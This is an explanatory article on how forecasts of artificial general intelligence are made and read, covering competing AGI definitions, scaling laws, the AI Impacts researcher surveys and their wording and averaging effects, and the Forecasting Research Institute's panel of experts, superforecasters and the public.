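# Forecasts of when AGI will arrive: how they are made, how belief in them spreads, and what cognitive scientists dispute

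## What an AGI forecast says and what scaling means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People in the field call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. Ideally a timeline gives a probability for each coming year, though most readers see a single date. Governments, companies and investors now plan around these dates. The dates differ by decades, partly because forecasters use "AGI" for different events.

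Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, that both may be right. The computer scientist is predicting when a capability will first exist, probably inside the company that developed it, while the economist is predicting a measurable change in the labour market, which can come only after employers have put the system to work. That delay can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the electrical delay may be a poor guide to AI.

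Forecasters who give similar dates can still disagree, because they may mean different things by AGI. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founders of Google DeepMind, both give dates near the end of the 2020s. Legg sees a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His proposed "Einstein test" for AGI is whether a system with only the knowledge of 1911 could derive general relativity. That is much closer to Legg's full AGI, so Hassabis expects the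 harder milestone some years earlier than Legg does.

### How the meaning of AGI slipped

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026) quoted alongside the new claim in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. At the briefing Brockman described AGI more loosely, as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggers anything in a contract, as it had in an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Siegler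 (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this description as an admission that AGI is now a marketing term.

Legg replied within two weeks that the announcement was premature. He accepted that organisations define AGI differently, but he also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition, according to a Chinese news site's account of his Financial Times interview (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 2026). Agreeing on a definition would therefore not have settled the dispute.

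The term "AGI" came from a small group of researchers who kept working on "thinking machines" through the 1990s, when the field was out of favour. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) traces how its meaning has changed since. The pioneers put the emphasis on "general". One of them, Ben Goertzel, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" that machines would pass on the way to superintelligence. Many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or a conscious machine. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objects that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that reading, AGI arrived several years ago, as he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, still doesn't call current systems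 AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet to learn.

Company leaders and researchers define AGI in other ways. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI associate it with Nobel-level work, the researcher Yann LeCun with an ability to operate in the physical world, and Elon Musk with a machine smarter than the smartest human. Some forecasts do not define AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, closes its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will mark that prediction right or wrong without a definition.

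### Milestones with fixed definitions

Forecasters who want a checkable answer replace "AGI" with a narrower milestone. Two such milestones come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a poll by the research group AI Impacts of people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The second milestone, full automation of labour, is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Researchers date the two milestones decades apart, even though an occupation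 is roughly a bundle of tasks and the dates should therefore be close.

Read literally, HLMI is a very high standard, because "every task" includes wiring a house as well as drafting a contract. Other surveys use the same initials for lower standards. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the H stands for "human-level", and machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human. Specialists also make mistakes about these definitions. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour in the ESPAI survey requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to leave deployment aside.

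The AI Futures Project, which models AI progress and published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses milestones inside an AI company. Its "Automated Coder" arrives when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher is a stronger system. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it can fully automate AI research and development, which takes coding ability plus "research taste" (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them) equal to that of the top human researcher. At that point, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on its best human researchers without AI. Such a system need not be good at law or medicine. Forecasters care about it because it could bring forward other AI capabilities, including what the group calls AGI, an AI at least as good as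 top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### How to read a median

A single forecast year usually comes from a curve that shows, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then, so the curve never falls. The forecaster's median is the year in which it crosses 50%.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published three points of such a curve for the Automated Coder in December 2025: 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A headline that gave only "2032" would omit that Lifland thought the milestone as likely to come after mid-2032 as before it, and gave it a 10% chance of coming after 2085. The curve is lopsided, with five years between the 10% and 50% points and more than fifty between the 50% and 90% points. Neither an Automated Coder in 2028 nor its absence in 2033 would refute such a forecast. Judging forecasters fairly requires many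 of their forecasts, or at least the probabilities they gave for nearer dates. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his own by a similar amount.

Few people have a full probability curve in mind, so Grace and colleagues ask each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fit a gamma distribution to these points, which is a flexible curve that starts from zero at the present and can have a long tail. Then they average all respondents' curves and find the year when the average reaches 50%.

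That year can differ from the middle answer in the group, though writers call both the "median". If three people put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the middle person's median is 2040. But the average probability is 45%, so the averaged curve crosses 50% later.

Many forecasts also depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote the date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume, when forecasting HLMI, that science continues without major negative disruption. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A reader who expects regulation to slow development would therefore expect later dates.

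### What a scaling law measures

The case for early dates leans heavily on scaling, which means improving AI by using more computation, more data or larger models. Its best-measured part concerns the way a language model learns. During training the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a number called the loss records how far off the predictions are. Loss falls with computation along a regular curve, a scaling law:

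L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and L(C) is the trained model's loss. L0 is the error that would remain no matter how large C became, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible error. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows. Researchers train a series of smaller models, fit L0, a and b to the results, and extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger model they haven't trained yet.

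If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the computation cuts it by about 21%, and halving it requires 2^20 times the computation, or roughly a million. Total loss falls by a smaller percentage because the floor, L0, doesn't change. If L0 is 1.7 and the reducible error is 1.0, the tenfold increase lowers the total from 2.70 to about 2.59, or 4%. Returns under such a law are dependable, but each further 11% cut in reducible error requires another tenfold increase in computation.

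The formula has no term for abilities such as writing a sound contract or finding a proof, so it does not show which abilities a model gains when its loss drops by 4%. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Legg on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he remarked that loss improves from one model to the next, "but it's just a number". Legg agreed that the question was hard, because AGI is about generality and it is much easier to build a test for one specific skill.

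### What companies scale today

The formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Companies now scale up other things as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time and agent scaffolding. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Computation at answer time lets a trained model work longer on a question, for instance by reasoning through intermediate steps. Scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and keeping it going through a long job.

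Astra draws on most of these. OpenAI trained it in the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas. *GPT-6 Astra* also credits years of research and investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended. The model works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs. Because so many ingredients are growing together, C no longer has one obvious meaning. The AI Futures Project, whose model depends on a single measure of "effective compute", concedes that treating training computation as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

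### Four claims about scaling

When people say that "scaling works", they may mean any of four things.

1. **Error falls predictably as computation grows.** The scaling law expresses this claim, and repeated measurement supports it well. It concerns prediction error only.

2. **Useful abilities keep rising.** The evidence here has to come from tests and from work done. Todd finds that all four drivers have kept delivering so far, and Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A smooth curve for loss could not have told anyone in advance which tasks would yield, or when.

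3. **Continued scaling of roughly current methods leads to AGI.** This is the scaling hypothesis. A trend in abilities bears on it only if nothing essential is missing from the methods and the tests capture what AGI requires. Kokotajlo, who has watched one supposed limit of deep learning after another give way, still regards two as plausible: learning continually while in use, and learning from little data. Measurement is a problem as well. One common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

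4. **Scaling gets there by a given date.** A date needs a finishing line, a rate of progress and a view on whether the rate will last. Chips, energy or investment could run short, and AI that helps with AI research could speed things up. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because it had improved its model of AI-assisted research. New evidence about AI itself mattered less.

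Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Someone can accept the scaling law and every benchmark result and still think that AGI needs an idea nobody has had, or accept the scaling hypothesis and still expect the money to run out before 2040. Showing that current methods lack some human faculty does not count against the scaling law. A clean loss curve is also very weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2028.

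### Who makes the forecasts

Four groups supply most of the published dates. AI researchers know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues say their own respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting. Superforecasters have a proven record on short-range questions, usually geopolitical ones, but nobody yet knows how far that skill carries over to an unprecedented event. Company leaders see unreleased models and internal results, and they also have products to sell and capital to raise. The public has the least technical information, though as voters, workers and customers they help decide how fast the companies can go.

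## How surveys of AI researchers arrive at a date

Many accounts of when AI researchers expect machines to match people give the year 2047. AI Impacts calculated that year from about 5,000 numbers that 1,714 people entered in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Any given respondent, and possibly every one, may not have given 2047 as an answer. Other reasonable ways of asking the question and combining the answers give dates from 2040 to well into the next century.

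### Who answers, and what AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts surveys people who published peer-reviewed research at a leading AI venue in the previous year. In 2022 it invited researchers from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 responded, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to more than 20,000 people and offered them payment. Between 5 and 24 October, 2,778 took part, or 15% of those contacted. Grace and colleagues believed this was the largest survey of AI researchers ever, but a University College London team has since reached more than 4,000. Their survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers attitudes to the technology.

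To keep the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) short, AI Impacts assigns many of its questions at random, so no respondent answers all of them. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is based on answers from 1,714 people, and the date for full automation of labour on answers from 774. News reports usually give the full sample of 2,778 for both.

AI Impacts words its timing questions in two ways and uses only one of them with each respondent. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for full automation). Both wordings give three points on a curve of the respondent's probability over time.

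### From three points to a single year

Anna and Ben are invented respondents. Anna gets the fixed-probability wording and answers 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 15 years for 50% and 35 years for 90%. Ben gets the fixed-year wording and answers 3% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40.

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each set of answers. The distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. With the shape set at 2, the probability that the milestone has arrived after t years is

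F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)·e^(−t/θ)

where θ is the scale. A scale of 9 years fits Anna's answers almost exactly, and a scale of 36 years comes within about one percentage point of each of Ben's. The next step is to average the two probabilities at every year.

| Years after the survey | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 3% | 17% |
| 20 | 65% | 11% | 38% |
| 28 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 31% | 62% |
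| 60 | 99% | 50% | 74% |

The average reaches 50% after 28 years, so a 2023 survey of these two people would give 2051 as its headline date. But Anna, whose own median is 15 years away, gives HLMI an 82% chance of arriving by then, and Ben, whose median is 60 years away, gives it 18%.

AI Impacts averages probabilities rather than years to limit any one person's influence, since nobody can give a probability below 0% or above 100%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and shows how much a few enormous answers can distort an average of years. Among people who got the fixed-probability wording, the middle answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. If Ben's median moved from 60 years to 200, the combined date would move from 28 years to about 43, while the plain average of the two medians would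 jump from about 38 years to about 108.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through every possible set of three points, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent put the chance of a milestone at 90% within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Still, the choice of curve affects the combined result much less than the choice of average. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

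### What the waves have found

In 2023 the combined forecast put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and the chance of full automation of labour at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. AI Impacts had asked nearly the same questions in two earlier waves, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Wave | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap in years |
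|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Surveys of AI researchers predate ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their standard for high-level machine intelligence was lower than ESPAI's. Ten years later, after a great deal of work on deep learning, the ESPAI date also fell between 2040 and 2050.

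In between, the dates moved both ways. The 2019 survey published as *Forecasting AI Progress* drew 524 respondents from 2,652 invitations. Its organisers also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Over those three years, that group's date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, even though machines had become much better at producing text and playing complex games. The HLMI date then came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

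That drop is unlikely to be chance, because Grace and colleagues found a difference far larger than random sampling would produce among people who got the fixed-probability wording. The extra venues don't seem to explain it either, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the 2023 group, held much the same opinions as everyone else.

Expectations for specific tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 waves shared 32 task questions, such as folding laundry or finding and patching a security flaw. The 50% dates for these tasks came forward by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, which left less room for movement. Even so, researchers brought the end point forward by 13 years while hardly changing their views about the steps on the way. That looks more like a change of mood about AI as a whole than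 a recalculation based on individual tasks.

AI Impacts ran another wave in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, though OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The 2023 respondents had put this 27 years away, in about 2050, so researchers' estimate moved later despite another year of progress.

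Slow publication weakens the whole series. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published. The 2023 answers, which people still quote as the view of AI researchers, date from when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The journal version of the 2023 survey appeared only in October 2025.

### Why tasks and occupations should not be 69 years apart

If an occupation is a set of tasks, HLMI would also mean full automation, so the chance of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year.

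The combined answers break this rule badly. They put the chance of HLMI by about 2050 at a little over 50%, but the chance of full automation by then at only about 20%. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. The forecast dates for the two have also been more than sixty years apart in every wave of the survey.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Their preprint and the journal version discuss several possibilities:

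- **An assumption about science.** Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This could account for some of the gap. To account for all of it, respondents would have to think such a disruption more likely than not by mid-century, since it would need to cut a probability of over 50% to 20%.
- **Working through examples.** Before the question on full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case may well give a later date for the whole set. The most popular nominations were computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77, so many respondents seem to have had work like their own in mind.
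- **Physical work.** "Occupation" may bring to mind a person with hands in a workplace, while "task" may suggest something done on a screen.
- **Adoption.** Respondents may have dated the time when employers actually replace people, the same misreading of the question that Sarma and colleagues made.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only slightly, because the question concerned single areas, such as computer vision, and reaching human level in one area is a much smaller achievement than reaching it in all of them.

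The gap has two possible explanations. Respondents may see HLMI and full automation as different events, in which case they took "every task" more narrowly than it is written, and 2047 is not their date for machines that can do all human work. Or they may see one event, and a change in the question's wording moves their answer by several decades. In either case, quoting 2047 alone could mislead, though that is the usual practice. Adamczewski found that the HLMI result has received far more coverage than the full automation result, even though AI Impacts gave them equal prominence.

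### How far the wording moves the date

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also has a large effect on the date. In 2023 the combined HLMI forecast reached 50% in 2040 among people who were given fixed probabilities, and in 2057 among those given fixed years. The fixed-year wording has produced later dates in every wave of the survey. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight, which gives a combined date of 2047.

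Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes forecasts later, as does asking for probabilities instead of years, and in the raw data the two effects add up. Researchers asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% gave a median of 2043 for tasks and 2093 for occupations. Those asked for the probability by a given year gave a median of 50% by 2063 for tasks and 10% by 2073 for occupations. The groups were similar and answered in the same month about what is arguably the same event.

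Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the wording of another part of the AI Impacts survey, its questions about human extinction. Wording can have an extreme effect on answers to such questions. In a separate study cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they had seen examples of low-probability events. Researchers with quantitative training may be less affected, but their answers about timing suggest that wording influences them too.

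Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts used the same pair of wordings each time. In 2023, even the wording that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. Researchers as a group did come to expect HLMI sooner, but it is much harder to say how soon they expected it.

### What the averaging hides

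A combined curve can also reflect the views of a minority. In the fixed-year group, the mean probability of full automation within 20 years was about 12%, but the median was 2%. Most respondents considered it close to impossible in that time, while a smaller number thought it quite likely and raised the mean. The headline "10% by 2037" therefore isn't a typical researcher's opinion. For dates around 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty, and the average falls between the clusters, where there are few answers.

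Opinion on HLMI is less polarised but still very wide. The middle 70% of respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at anywhere from 4% to 75%. Yet when AI Impacts also asked people in 2023 how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about its timing, 44% answered "Not much".

Adamczewski proposes a different summary, which pools the task and occupation questions and takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean. It gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date. He also reports that a quarter of researchers put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

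Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in using the median rather than the mean, so 2073 is not a definitive correction. If the questions describe different events, the pooled curve describes neither. His reanalysis does show how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, since a careful person can use the same answers to report 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the year when the chance reaches 50%. He suggests publishing the range of individual opinion, which depends far less on such choices.

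### The people who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If researchers who find AGI exciting or frightening were more willing to answer, the results overrepresent their views.

AI Impacts tried to avoid overrepresenting enthusiasts and campaigners by paying participants and revealing little about the content beforehand. Grace and colleagues then checked for signs of this bias. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit after learning the subject. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and a sample full of enthusiasts and campaigners would surely have produced a higher figure. The response rate was also ordinary, since surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%.

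Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that people underrate its robustness because of misunderstandings. The published checks support her against the simpler complaint that only believers reply. But they can compare respondents with non-respondents only on known characteristics, and the opinions of people who didn't reply are unknown. Suppose those who replied give HLMI by 2047 a 50% chance on average, and those who didn't would have given it 35%. The figure for everyone contacted would then be about 37%, and the 50% date would fall years later. The checks don't rule out a difference of that size, and non-respondents could just as well have given a higher probability than respondents.

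AI Impacts found that respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from other regions, so a survey that reached a different mix of countries would report a different year. The largest known source of error, however, is the questions themselves. The two wordings produced dates 17 years apart, and asking about tasks rather than occupations produced dates 69 years apart.

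### Whether researchers can forecast this at all

AI researchers know what current methods can do and have seen many predictions about their field succeed or fail. But studies in other fields have often found that experts forecast their own subjects poorly. Grace and colleagues also take the wide spread of answers as a sign of inaccuracy, since few respondents can be close to the truth when they differ this much.

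Averaging many guesses reduces independent errors, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. This is the usual defence of surveys, and the average of many poor guesses is sometimes quite accurate. But an error that everyone shares stays in the average however many people take part, and the wording of a question causes errors of this kind. Going from 738 respondents to 2,778 narrowed the statistical margin around the HLMI curve but could not reduce the bias from wording. The narrower margin in the published graph also does not mean that researchers had come to agree.

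No one has a track record on the main question, because HLMI has not happened and the 50% dates are decades away. The shorter-range task questions give some idea of researchers' forecasting skill, and they can be checked because AI Impacts defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2023 respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks to have at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The exceptions included installing the wiring in a new house, at 17 years, and proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, at 22. A wrong forecast about mathematics weakens the case for trusting the longer dates to within a decade, though it does not make the forecast about wiring wrong.

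### Surveys that do not ask for a date

The other researcher survey that people often quote in arguments about AGI comes from a March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey, answered by 475 people, most of them academics, contains no timeline. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

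The question is about the scaling hypothesis and includes no year. The answers are good evidence that doubt about the hypothesis is widespread among the people who replied. But the 76% who doubt it would include a researcher who expects AGI in 2032 through a new learning method, as well as one who expects it in 2150 or never. Someone in the remaining 24% might think scaling will work but take fifty years. The result therefore does not contradict the ESPAI dates, and it cannot be converted into a date.

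"Current approaches" is also vague. In early 2025 some respondents probably took it to mean larger models trained on more text. Others may have included reinforcement learning and extra computation at answer time, which have produced much of the progress since. A person with the same beliefs could answer "unlikely" under the first reading and "likely" under the second.

A more recent survey found that more than half of participating AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Three years earlier, AI Impacts had asked respondents what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. The two questions are too different for their results to show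 a trend.

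## What experts, superforecasters and the public expect

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). This allows a comparison between the groups that the AI Impacts surveys can't provide, because they cover only AI researchers. The institute sometimes repeats a question, which shows how far the same people have changed their minds.

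### Who is on the panel

The expert group has more than 330 members, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. Some of the 60 superforecasters come from a forecasting contest organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

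The public group has about 1,400 members, most of whom were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for having too many graduates or too few young people, but not for members' unusual willingness to keep answering long surveys. This "public" has therefore probably thought about AI more than most Americans have.

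LEAP is a standing panel, so it tracks changes of opinion better than the AI Impacts survey does, but its results depend heavily on whom the institute recruited. Its experts also come from more fields. An economist may know more than a computer scientist about how a technology spreads, but less about what the next model will be able to do.

Experts disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed roughly half of the spread in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and roughly half to the uncertainty that each expert expressed. If every expert adopted the same central estimate, about half of the spread would remain. The white paper also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. However, the median expert gave a 60% chance that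 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's system did so in 2026.

### The AGI question

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Human performance in 2025 is the standard, so the target doesn't rise if professionals get better at their jobs by using AI.

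This milestone is easier than high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts survey, because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than the person. It is harder than Shane Legg's minimal AGI, which has to match only what most people can typically do. Because the definition includes the word "every", a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the milestone for years. A footnote to the same article describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top is well above the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would imagine a harder test.

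Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

To remove the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, multiply the two answers:

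P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' answers thus imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065, which puts their overall median at about 2057. The same multiplication gives superforecasters about a 40% chance by 2047, so their overall median must also be later than the published year.

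These results are approximate, because the middle answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%. In the same order, they put the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 90% and 50%. The middle answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives about 29%, 72% and 25%, and the middle one is 29%. The exact figure for LEAP could be higher or lower than 40%, and calculating it would require the individual answers.

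By coincidence, the superforecasters' date of 2047 is also the one AI Impacts calculated from its 2023 survey. The AI Impacts date covers physical work, which LEAP's leaves out. It also allows for the possibility that the milestone never comes, whereas LEAP's date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If both dates were calculated on the same basis, LEAP's superforecasters would expect the milestone later than the AI Impacts respondents, even though they answered two and a half years after them.

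### A forecast about agreement

Strictly, the LEAP question is about what a majority of panelists will say. Someone who thinks that a qualifying system will appear in 2040, but that most of the panel won't accept it until 2045, should answer 2045. The institute had good reason to write the question this way, because it needs a way to settle the answer and no test covers every office job. But the panel could be slow to agree, as Legg's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra suggests. A majority could also accept a system too early, while it still fails in a few occupations that panelists know little about.

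An earlier LEAP question produced forecasts that were easy to misread. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match. Experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that most of the others will choose "moderate", thinks there is almost no chance that the panel as a whole will favor "rapid". The institute corrected the white paper after a reader objected. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

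### Where the three groups differ

The groups differ most clearly on software. LEAP asked when METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, would find that a model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

Yet the groups almost agreed about the near future. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the wave opened, and their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the wave had closed. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the answers about when the record would reach eight hours. Experts expected the record to multiply by about 2.3 in the eight months to December 2026, but they expected a similar increase,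 from 3.4 hours to eight, to take at least three more years. The public expected a similar step to take at least ten. It seems more likely that many panelists answered the two questions separately, without working out the growth rate that connects them, than that they foresaw a sharp slowdown after 2026.

LEAP's panelists also forecast AI's effect on society, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panelists forecast AI's 2040 level in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later.

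| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

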